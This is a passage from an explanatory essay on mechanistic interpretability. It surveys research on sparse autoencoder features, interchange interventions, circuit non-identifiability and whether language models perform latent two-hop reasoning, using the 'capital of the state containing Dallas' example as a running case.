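Some of the features responded to openings such as "I need to figure out". As an invented example, suppose one of these features reaches its maximum activation, 10, on the passage "I need to figure out whether n² is even. We know n is even, so let me write n as 2k." The first kind of counterexample might be "'I need to figure out' is the second song on the album and lasts three minutes", with an activation of 7. The second might be "Put n = 2k. Then n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), an even number", with an activation of 0.3. The feature is active for a song title and almost inactive for a proof, so a label such as "working out a problem" would be wrong.

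In the main configurations, Ma and colleagues tested 248 features in this way and found no genuine reasoning features. Gemini also made the final classifications, 236 of them with high confidence. Ma and colleagues found no genuine reasoning features among another 126 either, which came from other models and other ways of ranking candidates.

The researchers also amplified three top candidate features in Gemma-3-12B. They report "minimal changes" on the benchmarks in their abstract, but this is true of only one of the three. Amplifying another reduced accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. Galichin and colleagues saw gains at the same amplification strength, but they used a different model and features they had selected for improving performance. Neither result is strong evidence about whether a feature represents reasoning, since amplification can lower accuracy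 by disrupting the model in many ways and may raise it through the words it makes the model write.

### Why sparsity favours "wait"

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for expecting sparse autoencoders to find cue words. They imagine that a model's internal activity on reasoning text is the sum of two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

The first part is a stable cue of strength a, such as the trace of the word "wait", and always points in direction v₁. The second part has overall strength b and contains everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. The vector g spreads this second part randomly over k − 1 other directions.

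A sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty for every feature it uses. In this simplified setting, a penalty of λ makes the autoencoder shrink each component by λ/2 and drop any component smaller than that. The cue is one large component, so it shrinks a little but remains. The varied part consists of many small components, most of which are below λ/2 and are dropped.

Some numbers make the difference clear. Let a and b both be 1 and λ be 0.4, so that the cut-off is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. If the varied part is spread over 100 directions, each component has a typical size of 1/√100 = 0.1, which is below the cut-off. The theorem gives an upper limit on the share of the varied part's energy (its squared length) that survives on average:

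√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b.

Here u is 2 and the limit is about 5 per cent. With 400 directions, u is 4 and the limit is below 0.01 per cent. The two parts were equally strong at the start, but the autoencoder's description contains the cue and almost nothing else.

The result depends on the assumption that the varied part has no structure of its own. If checking an earlier step produced the same pattern in the language model whatever the subject and wording, that pattern would also be a single large component, and the autoencoder would keep it as it keeps "wait". The theorem shows that sparsity favours stable patterns. Experiments are needed to find out whether reasoning produces a stable pattern apart from its vocabulary. Ma and colleagues describe their theoretical model as simplified and present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

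### Whether the criteria are too strict

Ma and colleagues call their definition "intentionally strict". One could object that it separates reasoning from words too sharply for a system that reasons by writing. Once a model has written "wait", the word is part of its input and may lead it to check its work. A feature that promotes "wait" could then improve the model's answers while representing only the word. This would reconcile much of the evidence on both sides, because the features that Galichin and colleagues amplified could be useful controls even if the reasoning happens elsewhere. Ma and colleagues accept that features can be useful in this way, and object only to inferring from this that the features represent reasoning.

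There is also little reason to expect a single feature to represent a whole reasoning process, because reasoning takes several steps and a feature describes one aspect of the model's state at one moment. Similarly, a program can sort a list even though no single line of it does so by itself. In the Dallas graph, the claim of two-step reasoning is based on how groups of features affect one another, and none of those groups is labeled "reasoning". Ma and colleagues say that their results do not rule out that information is spread over many features, or that some features mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning.

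A more basic problem is that the contrast compares kinds of text, rather than moments when the model is reasoning with moments when it isn't. The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is a standard example of one that may require inference, but this method would count it as ordinary text because it contains no "therefore" or "wait". Web pages are full of sentences whose next word depends on combining facts. A feature that helped combine facts would be active on both kinds of text, so the contrast would never select it. Neither the negative result nor the positive result from ReasonScore therefore has much bearing on latent reasoning.

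The candidate features were also not very selective. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text. On average, a random reasoning passage activated one of these features more than a random ordinary passage did only 67 per cent of the time, where chance would give about 50. Features that barely separate the two kinds of text are poor candidates for representing reasoning, so we should expect a determined search to find counterexamples. Running the same search on features for concrete things would show how hard it is for any feature to pass. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to descriptions, translations and pictures of the bridge, which suggests that some features could pass a paraphrase test.

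The strict definition suits the claim it was designed to test, that a particular feature represents reasoning. Anyone who makes that claim should have to show that the feature still tracks reasoning when the wording changes, and none of the features Ma and colleagues examined passed that test.

### Readable features in random networks

Another result casts doubt on the interpretability scores themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on random-weight versions of the Pythia models, an open family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They either replaced the learned weights with random numbers or used the models as they were before training. Then they had a language model describe the features and measured how well the descriptions predicted which tokens would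 activate each feature.

In many settings, the descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that the same word had a different vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the readable features depend on each word having a consistent starting vector. A random network starts from the same vector for every occurrence of "cat", and its layers scramble that vector in much the same way each time. A sparse autoencoder can therefore devote a feature to "cat", and the label "the word cat" would be accurate, but it would describe information passed along from the input rather than a learned computation.

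Features from trained and random networks do differ in ways that the scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features represent more abstract things. In random networks, features at every layer responded to only one or a few tokens.

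Earlier work had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues partly agree, since random networks scored relatively low at their smallest model sizes and approached the scores of trained networks only as the models grew. In 2024 another group found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that in language a rare word usually goes with a rare concept, so even an untrained network passes on something meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

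*Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* was later retitled, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still cites it under its first title. The later title makes a narrower and better supported claim, which is about the scores. The paper does not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

### What this means for "Texas"

Labelling a feature "Texas" is a much weaker claim than labelling it "reasoning", and most of these doubts apply to it less. The word "Texas" is normally good evidence that a passage is about Texas, whereas a "reflection" feature that responds to "wait" may be responding to a misleading cue. The theorem even supports such labels, because a concept that recurs in many contexts is the kind of stable component that a sparse autoencoder keeps.

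The "Texas" feature also can't simply be responding to the word "Texas", which does not appear in the Dallas prompt. Features in a random network follow the tokens that are present, so one could respond to "Dallas" on this prompt, but it would hardly also be active on passages about Texan law and government. The model must have learned to connect the city with the state. When researchers swapped "Texas" for "California", the answer changed to match the new label, which gives the "Texas" label the second kind of support that Ronge and colleagues require.

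The label's exact meaning is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues grouped several features under Texas by hand, and if features with similar themes are hard to tell apart, some of them may represent something narrower than the state, such as its government, or broader, such as the American South. The methods of Ma and colleagues would help here. For example, a feature that was active for a passage about Texas hold 'em, the poker game, but inactive for "the Lone Star State" would be detecting the word "Texas" rather than representing the state.

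McDermott's warning applies more strongly to the description of the whole diagram than to a label like "Texas", which is supported by the passages that activate the features and by the swaps. "Two-step reasoning" describes the arrows between the nodes, and evidence about what the nodes represent cannot show that passing from one to the next is an inference.

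## What changing a feature can prove

A model could have a feature that accurately represents Texas and never use it, just as an engine doesn't need the thermometer that tracks its temperature. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output. Even then, the result supports some claims much better than others.

### From active to used

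*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Evidence for a claim on one rung does not establish a claim on the rung above. The paper's example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request, but the ladder also applies to the Texas example.

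| Strength of claim | Question about refusal | Question about Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Does activity at some layer predict whether the model refuses? | Are the Texas features active when the model answers "Austin"? |
| Intervention | Does changing that activity change how often the model refuses? | Does replacing the Texas features change the model's answers over a set of prompts? |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular request if the activity had been different? | Would the model have answered "Austin" to this particular prompt without the Texas features? |

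Two things can be correlated because they share a cause. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. Similarly, "Dallas" might activate the Texas features and, by a separate route, promote "Austin". An intervention can rule this out if changing the Texas features also changes the model's answer.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about neural networks very hard to verify, because even though a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one thing changed, the researcher has to specify what else stays fixed. For example, "without the Texas features" could mean setting those features to zero or to their average over other prompts, and the attention patterns could either stay as they were or respond to the change. These choices may lead to different answers.

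Joshi and colleagues also distinguish between what is enough to change an answer and what the model needs to produce it. Replacing Texas with California was enough to produce "Sacramento", but that does not show that the model needs the Texas features to produce "Austin", since the direct link from Dallas might be enough. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that later parts of a model sometimes compensate when researchers disable an earlier part. The model may therefore have been using a feature even if the answer survives that feature's removal.

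In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. The researchers judged the claims by verbs such as "encodes", which some papers use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than false findings.

### When a simple model describes a network

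Causal abstraction gives a testable meaning to claims about a whole mechanism, such as the claim that a model goes from the city to the state to the capital. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a foundation for finding algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network. Researchers write their hypothesis as a small program with named variables and match each variable to some part of the network's activity. Then they make the same swap in both.

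Let A be the program, N the network, and x and x′ two prompts. Let S be one of the program's variables and h the activity that researchers have matched to it. For that variable, the program describes the network if

N(x, with h copied from x′) = A(x, with S copied from x′)

for every pair of prompts. The share of pairs for which the two sides agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that research on large models aims in practice for an approximate version, with a less strict standard for how well the program and the network line up.

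For the Dallas prompt, the program first finds the state that contains the city, then looks up the fact about that state that completes the prompt. The predictions are most informative when the two prompts require different kinds of facts, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "The largest city in the state containing Oakland is".

| What researchers copy | Predicted answer when they copy it into the Dallas prompt | Predicted answer when they copy it into the Oakland prompt |
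|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Austin | Los Angeles |
| The city | Sacramento | Houston |
| The state | Sacramento | Houston |
| What the prompt asks for | Houston | Sacramento |
| The answer | Los Angeles | Austin |

The prompts that Lindsey and colleagues used all asked for capitals. Copying the city, the state or the answer from the California prompt into the Dallas prompt would therefore give "Sacramento" every time, so the changed answer does not by itself show that the copied features represent California rather than the word "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues did leave the "say Sacramento" features out of the swap, and the labels suggest that the other features represent California.

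Copying the city and copying the state also give the same predictions in the table. To separate them, researchers could copy the city from the Oakland prompt while holding the state at Texas. The program predicts "Austin", but a direct link from cities to capitals would favour "Sacramento". This test would help measure the shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A strict swap also inserts activity at the strength it had in the other run. Lindsey and colleagues instead amplified the new features and set the old ones to negative values. Their results show that the program's predictions hold under this strong change, but not whether they hold under the more natural one that the definition requires.

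### A path that opens only during the test

A swap can produce the predicted output through part of a network that normally has no effect. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, represents it in three hidden units as h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit holds the number but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. The third holds the number and carries it to the output.

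Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher copies in activity from a run where it was 5. Copying the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Copying along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that combines the other two units equally, also changes the output to 5. The two runs differ along v by 4/√2, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the original activity of (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5.

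The swap produces exactly the intended output, but it does so by activating the second unit, which is never active in a normal run. The unit that carries the number still holds 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for the direction that most changed the model's preference between the two names. Swapping activity along that direction reduced the preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7 per cent. But swapping the activity of the whole layer slightly increased that preference.

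At least three quarters of the dimensions inside that layer cannot affect what it adds to the residual stream, so the search can combine many inactive directions with dormant ones. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5 per cent after the same removal.

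Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as real facts about a network's geometry and argue that the test rejects good explanations. In the small network, they keep only the part of the third unit's direction that can affect the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even the unit that carries the number seems to fail the test.

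That result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length makes the output 5 again. The example therefore does not show that their test rejects the third unit. But they concede that their labels for the small network are artificial, because rotating its hidden layer would let the illusory direction take the place of the real one. They think redescribing GPT-2 in a similar way would require mixing activity from different components.

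Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, since their own swaps on a simple reasoning task in another model reached about 85 per cent. They add that a large percentage reduction means little if the model barely preferred one name to the other. But GPT-2 Small typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1 on these sentences. A reduction of 46.7 per cent would bring that down to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even if it rarely changes the answer.

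The Dallas swaps are less vulnerable to this problem because Lindsey and colleagues did not search for a direction that would turn "Austin" into "Sacramento". They also changed what the MLPs add to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. But the negative values they gave the Texas features never occur in a normal run and may have activated something usually dormant.

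### Several circuits that fit the same network

Interventions can fail to show which method a network uses, because several accounts can pass the same tests even when every swap uses normal pathways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

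A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each was small enough for the researchers to examine every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, more than 500 possible interpretations as a combination of logical operations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

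The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, so a model that has to use its capacity efficiently may allow fewer interpretations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers.

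These networks are far simpler than a transformer, so the result may not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

Similarly, the Dallas swaps do not distinguish between two possible programs. One reaches the capital only through the state, while the other adds a weak direct link from the city. Both predict the same answers to all five swaps, provided that the route through the state outweighs the direct link. The direct arrow in the attribution graph is evidence for the second program, but only if the graph is accurate.

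### Mappings that do the work themselves

Researchers compare a program with a network by mapping the program's variables to the network's activity. They usually keep the mapping simple, for example by matching each variable to a few directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, with perfect swap accuracy.

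The proof assumes that different inputs produce different internal states at every layer, and that each possible output has some state at every layer that leads to it. It also assumes that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps.

If every prompt produces a different internal state, that state identifies the prompt. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then calculate what the algorithm would output after a swap and choose a state that makes the network produce that output. Because the mapping does the calculation, the match between the network's output and the algorithm's shows very little about how the network works.

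Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the task with two names, using the Pythia family of open models. Their mappings reached 100 per cent swap accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Simple linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

When the researchers tested a complicated mapping on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. This suggests keeping mappings simple and testing them on new items. However, networks may hold some information in a more complicated form that simple mappings would miss. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their intuition in favour of linear mappings, so how complex a mapping should be remains a matter of judgement.

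The Dallas swaps used directions that a transcoder had learned without being given a program about states and capitals. The researchers chose and grouped features by hand, which gave them some freedom, but far less than a complicated mapping would have given them. Sutter and colleagues' result is therefore a bigger problem for studies that train a mapping to fit the hypothesis being tested than for the Dallas swaps.

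### Checking the tools on a known mechanism

Attribution graphs can also leave out steps, because the penalty on active features can lead a transcoder to take fewer steps than the model does. Suppose that in the model, A produces B at layer 10, B produces C at layer 20, and B never occurs without A. The transcoder could use one feature for A that writes the right outputs at both layers, which would incur a smaller penalty than separate features for A and B. The graph would then show A leading straight to C, even though the model goes through B. The number and order of steps in a graph therefore depend partly on the tool, as the Copenhagen example also showed.

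Researchers can look for such distortions by tracing a mechanism they already understand. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons in its MLPs that promote two-digit endings greater than the starting year's and suppress smaller ones. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an attempt to recover this mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder of almost 590,000 features.

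The researchers built a graph for the sentence about 1711 and selected the features with the most direct influence on the likeliest answers. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and measured which endings each feature promoted. Several features promoted larger numbers, as the known mechanism does, but the match was only partial:

- The most influential feature for the ending "18" favoured endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790.
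- Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was exactly 11.
- One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.
- An unexpected feature promoted even endings after odd starting years. It was also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire concludes that the transcoder found relevant structure but gave a less clean picture than the original study. Some features looked "more like special-case lookups" than the neurons did. A transcoder could make a fairly general operation look like a collection of stored cases, so someone who found only narrow features in a graph could wrongly conclude that the model has no general mechanism.

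But the comparison also had limitations. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, which favours features that suit the number 11, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect on the output separately, which leaves out interactions between features.

Wu and colleagues used swaps to study another known mechanism in GPT-2 Small, the one that completes sentences with two names. Earlier research had found that certain attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, pass information to later layers about which name to avoid. Swap accuracy for the order of the names rose from about 11 per cent before one of the layers containing these heads to about 69 per cent after it. This location matched the earlier account, but swapping any single head in that layer failed, even when it was one of the two heads that the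 earlier research had identified. The information seems to be spread across many heads.

### Whether a short account exists

Better tools might remove some of these mismatches, but a sceptic can argue that a network's behaviour may have no short explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that mechanistic interpretability assumes that a simpler algorithm can explain the behaviour and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. They cite research in which networks kept most of their performance after developers removed many connections, which gives the assumption some support. But a smaller network can still be too complicated for a person to understand.

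Training also rewards accurate predictions, whether or not the model reaches them in tidy steps. Thousands of small influences could produce "Austin" as reliably as a sequence that a person can follow. In that case, a diagram with a few labelled boxes would be a convenient summary, and "two-step reasoning" might describe the diagram better than the model. The method succeeds on only about a quarter of prompts, which fits this view but could also mean that short explanations exist and the tools often miss them.

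Defenders can reply that an account can be useful without being complete or unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. The account that goes from city to state to capital leaves out most of what happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it correctly predicted the model's answers after five swaps. A description unconnected to the model's computation would be unlikely to do so well.

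Joshi and colleagues think such success is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. They cite detectors built on sparse autoencoder features, which worked on one kind of data and failed when the data changed. A partial account is therefore most convincing when it predicts results for prompts unlike the ones it was based on.

### A stronger intervention study

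To test the Dallas account more thoroughly, researchers could choose several hundred pairs of cities at random and vary what the prompts ask about each state. They would keep obscure cities in the sample even if the transcoder handled them badly. If they could not find any features for the state in a prompt, they would count that prompt as a failure of the method, because leaving it out would make the method look more reliable than it is.

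Before making any swaps, the researchers would fix the feature labels and groups, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and the strength of each change. They would also write down what each rival account predicts, including one with a direct link from the city to the answer. Swaps of randomly chosen features of similar strength would show how often a disturbance alone changes the answer.

A larger sample would make the result much more precise. If the true success rate were only 55 per cent, five successes out of five would still occur about one time in 20. By the same standard, 200 successes out of 200 would exclude any rate below about 98.5 per cent. Both calculations assume a random sample, but the published swaps were not chosen at random.

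A mixed result could be just as useful if the researchers published every failure. If 80 of 200 swaps failed, the researchers could check whether the failures mostly involved cities that often appear in text alongside their state capitals. If they did, that would suggest that the model uses the state for some cities and a remembered link for others.

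## Combining two facts or remembering the answer

The Dallas experiment tested one prompt, and a model could easily have remembered the answer. Other researchers have put thousands of two-hop questions to dozens of models, and much of their work has gone into excluding questions that a model could answer from memory.

### Composition and shortcuts

A two-hop question has the form g(f(x)). In "When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?", x is the book, f finds a book's author and g finds a person's birth year. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) call a model's processing compositional if it computes f(x), John Boyne, on the way to the answer, 1971. They call it direct if the model gets from the title to the year with no detectable trace of the author, as would be expected if it used a shortcut.

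Combining two facts and remembering the answer give the same result until one of the facts changes. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it attributes the book to someone else. A model that combines the two facts will give the new author's birth year, while a model with a stored link from title to year will still answer 1971. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, editing the simple facts will never be enough to update the complex ones.

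Failures are informative too. A model may answer both single questions correctly and still get the combined question wrong. Researchers call the share of such failures the compositionality gap:

gap = (both hops correct, combined answer wrong) / (both hops correct).

A model that could always combine the facts it recalls would have a gap of zero. Ofir Press and colleagues described the gap in 2022 and found that it did not shrink as GPT-3 models got larger. The larger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them.

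### Evidence for each hop

The first large studies, from 2024, used models that are now several generations old. Their percentages are therefore mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have built on their methods.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues studied versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used 45,595 prompts that combined facts in 52 different ways. One example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

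To look for the first hop, the researchers took the model's internal state at the end of the phrase about the singer and used the model's final matrix to turn it into a probability for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the prompt so that it no longer described him, either by naming the song "Thriller" or by replacing "the singer" with "a plagiarist". If the description made no difference, the original prompt would give the higher probability half the time. When they changed the song, the original prompt gave the higher probability at the best layer in 71 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 78 per cent for the largest. When they replaced "the singer", the figures were 63 and 76 per cent.

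Changing the relation is the more useful test. If the model only associated "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder, that association would be just as active when the prompt mentions a plagiarist of the song as when it mentions the singer. The difference between the two suggests that the model's recall depends on the relation as well as the song.

For the second hop, the researchers nudged the internal state in the direction that most increased the probability of "Stevie Wonder". This moved the model's prediction closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in 64, 65 and 61 per cent of cases for the three models, in order of size. Chance would give 50 per cent. Unlike the evidence for the first hop, this evidence did not grow with model size.

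In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on the same prompt in up to 46 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent by chance. Results varied widely between kinds of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 kinds passed a threshold that the researchers regard as strong evidence. Their abstract says that in such cases the model uses the two-hop route in more than 80 per cent of prompts, but the threshold for both hops together was 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent.

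These tests count how often an effect goes in the expected direction but ignore its size, so a nudge that barely alters the prediction counts as much as one that would change the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the route they measured may not be the main one that determines the output. Their results show that a route through the bridge entity often exists, but the Texas swaps are better evidence that a model relies on one.

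### Why the bridge entity can appear too late

The compositionality gap may arise because a transformer runs through its layers only once for each token. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) develops this explanation with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Suppose Lennon becomes available at layer 20, but the link from Lennon to Ono is at layer 10. The model contains both facts, but by the time it gets to Lennon, it has already passed the layer that could link him to Ono. Writing out the intermediate step solves the problem, because the name "John Lennon" then enters the model again at the first layer.

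Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the layer at which each entity appears. They copied an internal state from the two-hop prompt into a second prompt that contained short descriptions, such as one saying that Syria is a country in the Middle East. The model continued the second prompt by describing whatever the copied state represented. The order in which the entities appeared was consistent with a two-step computation. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 7.7 on average, at the last token of the song's title. Information that affected the answer then moved to the end of the prompt at around layer 15, and the answer became readable there at around layer 17.

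If models fail because the bridge entity appears too late, it should appear at a later layer when they answer incorrectly. On average, it did in four of the six models the researchers studied. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, it appeared at layer 8.9 when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it did not. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed, so lateness cannot explain every failure.

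Biran and colleagues also tried to repair the failures. They took the internal state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This method, called back-patching, runs the later state through layers the model has already passed. Depending on the model and the position, it produced the correct answer in 32 to 66 per cent of cases where the model could recall both facts but had failed to combine them.

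Those figures are generous, because a case counted as a success if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and the researchers identified the successful ones only afterwards. Back-patching also gives the model more computation in general. The result shows that back-patching could correct many of the failures. It supports the explanation based on layer order but doesn't rule out others.

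*Layer-Order Inversion* challenges the idea that models generally work through the hops in order. The study applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on correctly answered questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, however, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the position of the first item, at layer 5.6.

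The paper's explanation is that early layers recall many related items at once, including some that belong to later hops, and that later layers select among them. This resembles spreading activation more than a series of deductions. But an answer may also become readable early because the wording of the question makes it likely. For instance, a question that asks for a continent has few possible answers, and a model could have several of them active before it has worked anything out. The model may therefore still need the bridge entity to choose an answer that was available early.

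### Excluding answers that a model could remember

All of these studies used real facts, so some correct answers may have come from memory. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could still answer after they deleted the song or the word "performer". Yang, Kassner and colleagues went further in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) by checking training text for their question set, SOCRATES.

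One question shows how the filtering works: which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. The question would have to pass these checks:

1. **No other simple relation between the first item and the answer.** Johansson was born in the United States, so a model that ignored the Olympics and gave her country of birth would be right. The researchers excluded such cases.
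2. **No shared document.** They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and removed a question if any name for the first item appeared in the same document as any name for the answer.
3. **No successful guess.** They replaced Johansson with "the person", or left out the birth altogether. If a model still answered "United States", they excluded the question for that model.
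4. **No written step.** If a model wrote "1984" before its answer, they excluded that attempt.
5. **Both facts known.** They counted a question only if the model could answer its two parts separately.

The Johansson question fails the first check and, like the Dallas question, would almost certainly fail the second. The researchers also examined an older set of questions about celebrities. For all 468 that asked for the capital of a celebrity's country, the celebrity and the capital appeared together somewhere in one public collection.

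After filtering, 7,232 questions remained. The researchers tested 41 models, and these were the results for the two best:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96 per cent of the questions have a year as their bridge entity. The high scores for countries come from at most 166 questions, and fewer after the researchers excluded those that relied on facts a model didn't know or had answers it could guess. These high scores are still hard to explain by remembered answers. In a typical question, the model must name the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located, and the university and the anthem never appeared in the same document.

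When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it gave the right combined answer in 92.8 per cent of the cases where it could answer both parts separately. The low scores on questions involving years arose when it had to find the year without writing it down, so they do not mean that the questions were too obscure.

A general ability to find a bridge entity and then look up a fact about it should work for years as well as countries. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that models may see facts about countries together, or already combined, more often during training. They also used Patchscopes to examine a smaller model, Mistral 7B, and could read the bridge entity from its internal state more often when that entity was a country. Some failures with years may therefore occur because the model never forms the year as an intermediate result, which it needs for the second step.

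The public collections are only a substitute for the models' real training data, which most companies keep secret, so the researchers also studied OLMo 7B, a model whose developers have published its full training text in the order it was used. In 110 cases, OLMo gave both single facts correctly at some point in its training and was probably not guessing. In 13 of these it also gave the correct combined answer at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. The number is small, and checking hundreds of saved versions of the model gave each case many chances to succeed. But the first item and the answer had never appeared together in any text OLMo had been trained on, so it could not have copied a link between them.

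### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers can rule out remembered answers more cleanly by using facts made up for the experiment. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented people and cities and taught models about them through fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of texts. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question asks for the city where Russ's spouse was born.

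No text on the internet connects this Russ with Showing, so a model that reliably gives the right city without writing any steps must have combined the two facts. Using invented facts lets researchers control everything the model has learned about the link, whereas with real facts they have to search for every possible shortcut and may miss one.

The researchers created 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, they also trained the models on the combined question and its answer, to show them what to do. For the other 243, they taught only the single facts and kept the combined questions for the test. They used Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models learned the single facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they performed at chance level. The two open models, where the researchers could measure this,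 gave the right city about the same low probability as a city that belonged to a different question.

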